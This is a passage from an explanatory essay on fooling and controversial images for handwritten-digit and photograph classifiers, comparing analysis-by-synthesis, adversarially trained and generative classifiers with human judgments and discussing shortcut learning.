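With their settings of $\alpha = 440$ and $\eta = 0.000039$, a digit gets about 90% if its score is −0.013 and the others are much lower. Suppose the decoder for 1 gives a static image a score of −0.05 and the other nine give it −0.08 (these scores are invented). The lead is $440 \times 0.03 = 13.2$, so an ordinary softmax would give 1 a confidence of 99.998%. But $e^{440 \times (-0.05)}$ is only about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, more than 100,000 times smaller than $\eta$. Every term in the formula is therefore almost exactly $\eta$, and each digit gets 10%.

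A search can only raise the confidence by finding an image that at least one decoder can draw well, so its images have to become more like handwriting. The constant also affects images that mix a stroke with other marks, as the evolved 1s probably do. If no decoder can draw the extra marks, they lower all ten scores by roughly the same amount. Softmax alone would give about the same confidence as before, because the differences between the scores stay about the same. With the added constant, the confidence falls towards 10%, just as a person might hesitate to call a bar surrounded by clutter a 1.

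The same constant did not help ordinary convolutional networks. When the rival terms are negligible, a confidence of 90% requires

$$\frac{e^{z} + \eta}{e^{z} + 10\eta} \geq 0.9, \quad \text{or} \quad e^{z} \geq 80\eta,$$

where $z$ is the top logit. For the ordinary network, Schott and colleagues used $\eta = 143{,}900$, so $z$ has to be at least 16.3. They had chosen this value so that the median test digit would get 90%. Noise that passes the 90% mark must therefore have a top logit about as high as that of a typical handwritten digit.

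To produce these fooling images, the search must therefore have found noise that strongly raised the target digit's own logit. Very low logits for the other nine digits would not have been enough, because the constant makes an image with only that advantage score badly. A high score means that the image is close to a drawing of the digit in analysis by synthesis, but not in an ordinary network.

The new classifier got 99.0% of MNIST test digits right, so it lost almost no accuracy by learning to draw digits. However, it is slow, and a first attempt on CIFAR-10 photographs reached only 54%. Schott and colleagues point out that its structure prevents attackers from calculating gradients directly, which may have given it an unfair advantage in their tests.

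### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Golan and colleagues got around this difficulty by estimating the gradients numerically, from how a classifier's outputs change when the image changes. They also made the classifiers compete. For each pair, they searched for an image that one classifier $A$ labels as digit $a$ and the other, $B$, labels as digit $b$. They call such images controversial stimuli. The two classifiers can't both be right, so a person's answer must count against at least one of them. The search maximised

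$$c(x) = \min \{\, p_A(a \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(b \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(a \mid x) \,\}.$$

The score is high only if all four parts are high. A score of 0.75, the lowest that Golan and colleagues accepted, means that $A$ gives at least 75% to $a$ and at most 25% to $b$, while $B$ gives at least 75% to $b$ and at most 25% to $a$. They also replaced each classifier's softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs, so that a classifier could reject all ten digits.

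They compared nine digit classifiers. Seven were discriminative, including one with an unusual way of reading out its answer:

- a small version of VGG, a standard convolutional network, with ordinary training
- the same network trained on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs as well as digits
- a predictive coding network and a capsule network, which both process an image over several rounds
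- the same capsule network, but with the answer chosen by how well it can redraw the image as each digit
- two adversarially trained networks, one with a limit on the change to each pixel and one with a limit on the total size of the change

The other two models, analysis by synthesis and a kernel density estimator, were generative. The estimator stores the training digits and scores an image by how close it is to the stored examples of each class.

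When the search started from noise and paired two discriminative networks, the images generally meant nothing to people. When it paired a discriminative network with a generative classifier or the redrawing capsule network, the image was almost always a readable digit, and people saw the digit that the generative or redrawing classifier had chosen. The numerical search could therefore raise the confidence of analysis by synthesis after all, but it did so with images that people could read as digits.

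People and the analysis-by-synthesis model both classify one of these images as a 7, while the small VGG network classifies it as a 3. The network must have given 7 a probability of no more than 25%, so whatever drove its answer outweighed the strokes that people recognize as a 7. If LeNet behaves the same way, it could respond to the upright bar in an evolved 1 while less visible details still determine the label.

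In the formal test, 30 people rated 720 controversial images (20 from each of the 36 pairs of classifiers) and 100 real MNIST digits. For each image, they rated from 0% to 100% how likely each digit was to be present, and they could give all ten digits 0%. The table shows the average correlation between a classifier's probabilities and one person's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Classifier | Test error | All images | Controversial images | Real digits |
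|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by synthesis | 1.00% | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule network, redrawing | 0.29% | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Kernel density estimator | 3.21% | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Adversarial training, limit on total size | 1.07% | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Small VGG, trained with non-digits | 0.59% | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
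| Capsule network, usual output | 0.24% | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Adversarial training, limit per pixel | 1.47% | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

The two capsule network rows come from the same trained network. Choosing the digit by how well the network could redraw the image raised the correlation on controversial images from 0.439 to 0.566, so how a classifier uses what it has learned can matter as well as how it was trained.

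No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did. The classifier that best predicted people's ratings of strange images was not the best at predicting their ratings of real digits. The two generative classifiers were the worst at predicting ratings of real digits, although analysis by synthesis misclassified only 1% of the MNIST test set. It may have assigned lower confidence than people did to unusual but legible handwriting.

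Golan and colleagues also tested whether something other than the generative approach could explain the result. Training ten separate VGG networks, one per digit, did not make the images readable, so having a separate model for each class is not enough. Using features from a network trained on photographs did not make them readable either. When the search started from real digits instead of noise, the analysis-by-synthesis model still matched people's judgments best.

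A difference between the two adversarially trained networks may help to explain the failure in Schott and colleagues' test. Images for the network trained with a limit on the total size of an attack's changes showed traces of readable digits. That limit was 2.0, which allows an attack to turn four black pixels fully white (since $\sqrt{4} = 2$), whereas a limit of 0.3 per pixel doesn't allow it to turn even one fully white. Training on such changes may have made the network depend less on isolated dots and more on strokes.

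### Robust classifiers for photographs

Adversarial training has made a much clearer difference on photographs. Earlier work had found that raising a class's score in an adversarially trained network produces images that strikingly resemble the class. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions for many noisy copies of an image.

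In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) propose that this is because such a network responds less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that turn one realistic image into another. Its gradient then points mostly towards other realistic images. With a digit, the network would ignore a white dot in the corner but respond when a stroke gets longer. There is no obvious reason why a network that only thresholds its pixels would treat these two changes differently.

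Even so, robust networks do not necessarily categorise images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 controversial images for four adversarially trained photograph classifiers. Their evolutionary search changed the inputs to an image generator instead of the pixels, so every image contained something like an object. Sixty people then chose between the two labels the classifiers had given. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3%.

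The average over the four classifiers has to be about 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair label every image differently and a person choosing between the two labels always agrees with exactly one of them. If one of the four had categorised the images as people do, it would have scored about as well as the other participants and the rest would have scored lower, but none stood out.

Reznik and colleagues avoid this problem in a second comparison, which tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with a person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is smaller than in the first comparison but still substantial, and more robust classifiers showed no sign of agreeing with people more often. Reznik and colleagues suggest generative classifiers as a possible remedy, but say that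 nobody has yet tested whether these classifiers draw more human-like boundaries between categories on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A readable image would be stronger evidence of genuine features if generative classifiers were also less prone to shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that they are. An ordinary classifier learns little more once a shortcut gives it the right answer with high confidence, as in the experiments with a pixel planted in each digit. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, so it has to learn more than the shortcut.

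None of the five datasets used to test this consists of digit images. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 32.2% with ordinary training and 79.4% with a generative classifier. The generative classifier also did best under changed conditions on the other four datasets. On a set of online comments, however, its accuracy under unchanged conditions was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training.

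A model that learns about every feature may still rely on some more than others. Li and colleagues examined this in a simple artificial problem with two classes, $y = \pm 1$. A core feature has mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With its scale set to 1, a shortcut feature equals $y$ 90% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. More than a thousand other features are pure noise.

Their generative classifier here was linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class. With unlimited data, and since the features are independent within each class, it gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance. For the core feature with $\sigma = 0.15$, this is

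$$\frac{2}{0.15^2} \approx 89.$$

The shortcut's averages are 0.8 and −0.8, and its variance is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so its weight is $1.6 / 0.36 \approx 4.4$. The classifier therefore gives the core feature about 20 times as much weight as the shortcut. In the experiments, it made almost no use of the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands.

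Raising $\sigma$ to 0.6 reduces the core feature's weight to $2/0.36 \approx 5.6$, barely more than the shortcut's. In the experiments, the generative classifier then did worse than the ordinary one under both the original and changed conditions. Generative classifiers of this kind give more weight to features that vary little within a class, whether or not those features belong to the class.

This preference could backfire with digits. The base of a 2 varies a lot, since some people write a loop and others a flat line. If the total amount of ink varied less among 2s, a generative classifier might give it more weight than the shape of the base. A pixel planted in the same place in every 2 has no variation, so the formula would give it unlimited weight. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour matched the label more often than shape did, and a generative classifier would probably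 have preferred colour too.

### Better features or a better picture of digits?

The readable images may therefore mean that the generative classifiers rely on genuine features, or only that they have learned what digits look like. Bayes' rule separates the two possibilities. For a generative classifier, the logarithm of the probability of an image given a digit is

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y).$$

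The first term on the right measures how strongly the image indicates this digit rather than another. The second measures how likely the image is to occur at all, and the third does not depend on the image. A search that raises the left-hand side can produce a readable digit mainly because of the second term. Jiang and colleagues' discriminator similarly made the images for LeNet realistic without changing how LeNet distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

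Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that even an ordinary classifier contains such a hidden model of appearance. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change which image gives the highest logit. They propose treating each logit as an unscaled measure of how likely an image is within its class. Under this interpretation, an image that maximises a logit is a sample from the hidden model and may reveal little about how the classifier separates classes.

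They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Some kinds of training brought the hidden model closer to real photographs, and one moved it further away. A separate classifier then tried to recognise the images each network produced.

| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Hidden model closer to real photographs | 72.20% | 72.75% |
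| Penalty on steep gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Hidden model further from real photographs | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The network with the least recognisable images classified real photographs slightly better than one of the networks with much more recognisable ones. How recognisable a network's images are is therefore a poor guide to how well it classifies. (The judge was another network, so the last column measures readability to people only indirectly.)

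This criticism applies less to the evolved digits, because Nguyen and colleagues selected images by confidence rather than by logit. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit would not have changed their search. But this also means that the search could not use any information about appearance that LeNet's logits might contain, which may be one reason so few of the images were readable.

A model can be good at capturing how digits look but mediocre at classifying them. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that knowing which of ten digits an image shows shortens its description by at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, while their models needed hundreds of bits for the whole image. Training on appearance alone therefore barely penalizes a model for getting the digit wrong. Of their three MNIST models, the one that described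 the images in the fewest bits was also the least accurate, at 96.9%, compared with 99.0% and 99.3% for the others.

Their digit models easily rejected random images as non-digits, which suggests that they would also reject the evolved static. But they might not reject every fooling image. Fetaya and colleagues prove that a generative classifier can be almost perfect by the usual statistical measures and still make confident mistakes on slightly altered inputs to which it assigns a high likelihood.

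Golan and colleagues' kernel density estimator is the clearest case of readable images without an understanding of strokes. Its score for digit $y$ is based on

$$p(x \mid y) \propto \sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 / 2s^2},$$

where the $x_i$ are the stored training images of that digit and $s$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An image can score highly as a 7 only if it is close, pixel by pixel, to some handwritten 7s. It therefore has to look like one, although the method has learned nothing about top bars or diagonals.

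It also depends heavily on where the digit is. If an upright stroke three pixels wide moves three pixels sideways, the old and new strokes no longer overlap. Both then count as errors, so the squared distance between the two images is twice that between the original and a blank image. By this measure, a blank image is more like the original 1 than the shifted 1 is. The estimator works on MNIST largely because every digit is centred, and it would do badly on uncentred handwriting.

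A similar check would be useful for analysis by synthesis, which also compares images pixel by pixel. If it still classified 1s correctly when they were moved, slanted or written with a different pen, its readable images would be much better evidence of genuine features. Schott and colleagues' tests of small perturbations and random noise don't show whether it would, because neither changes how or where the digit is written.
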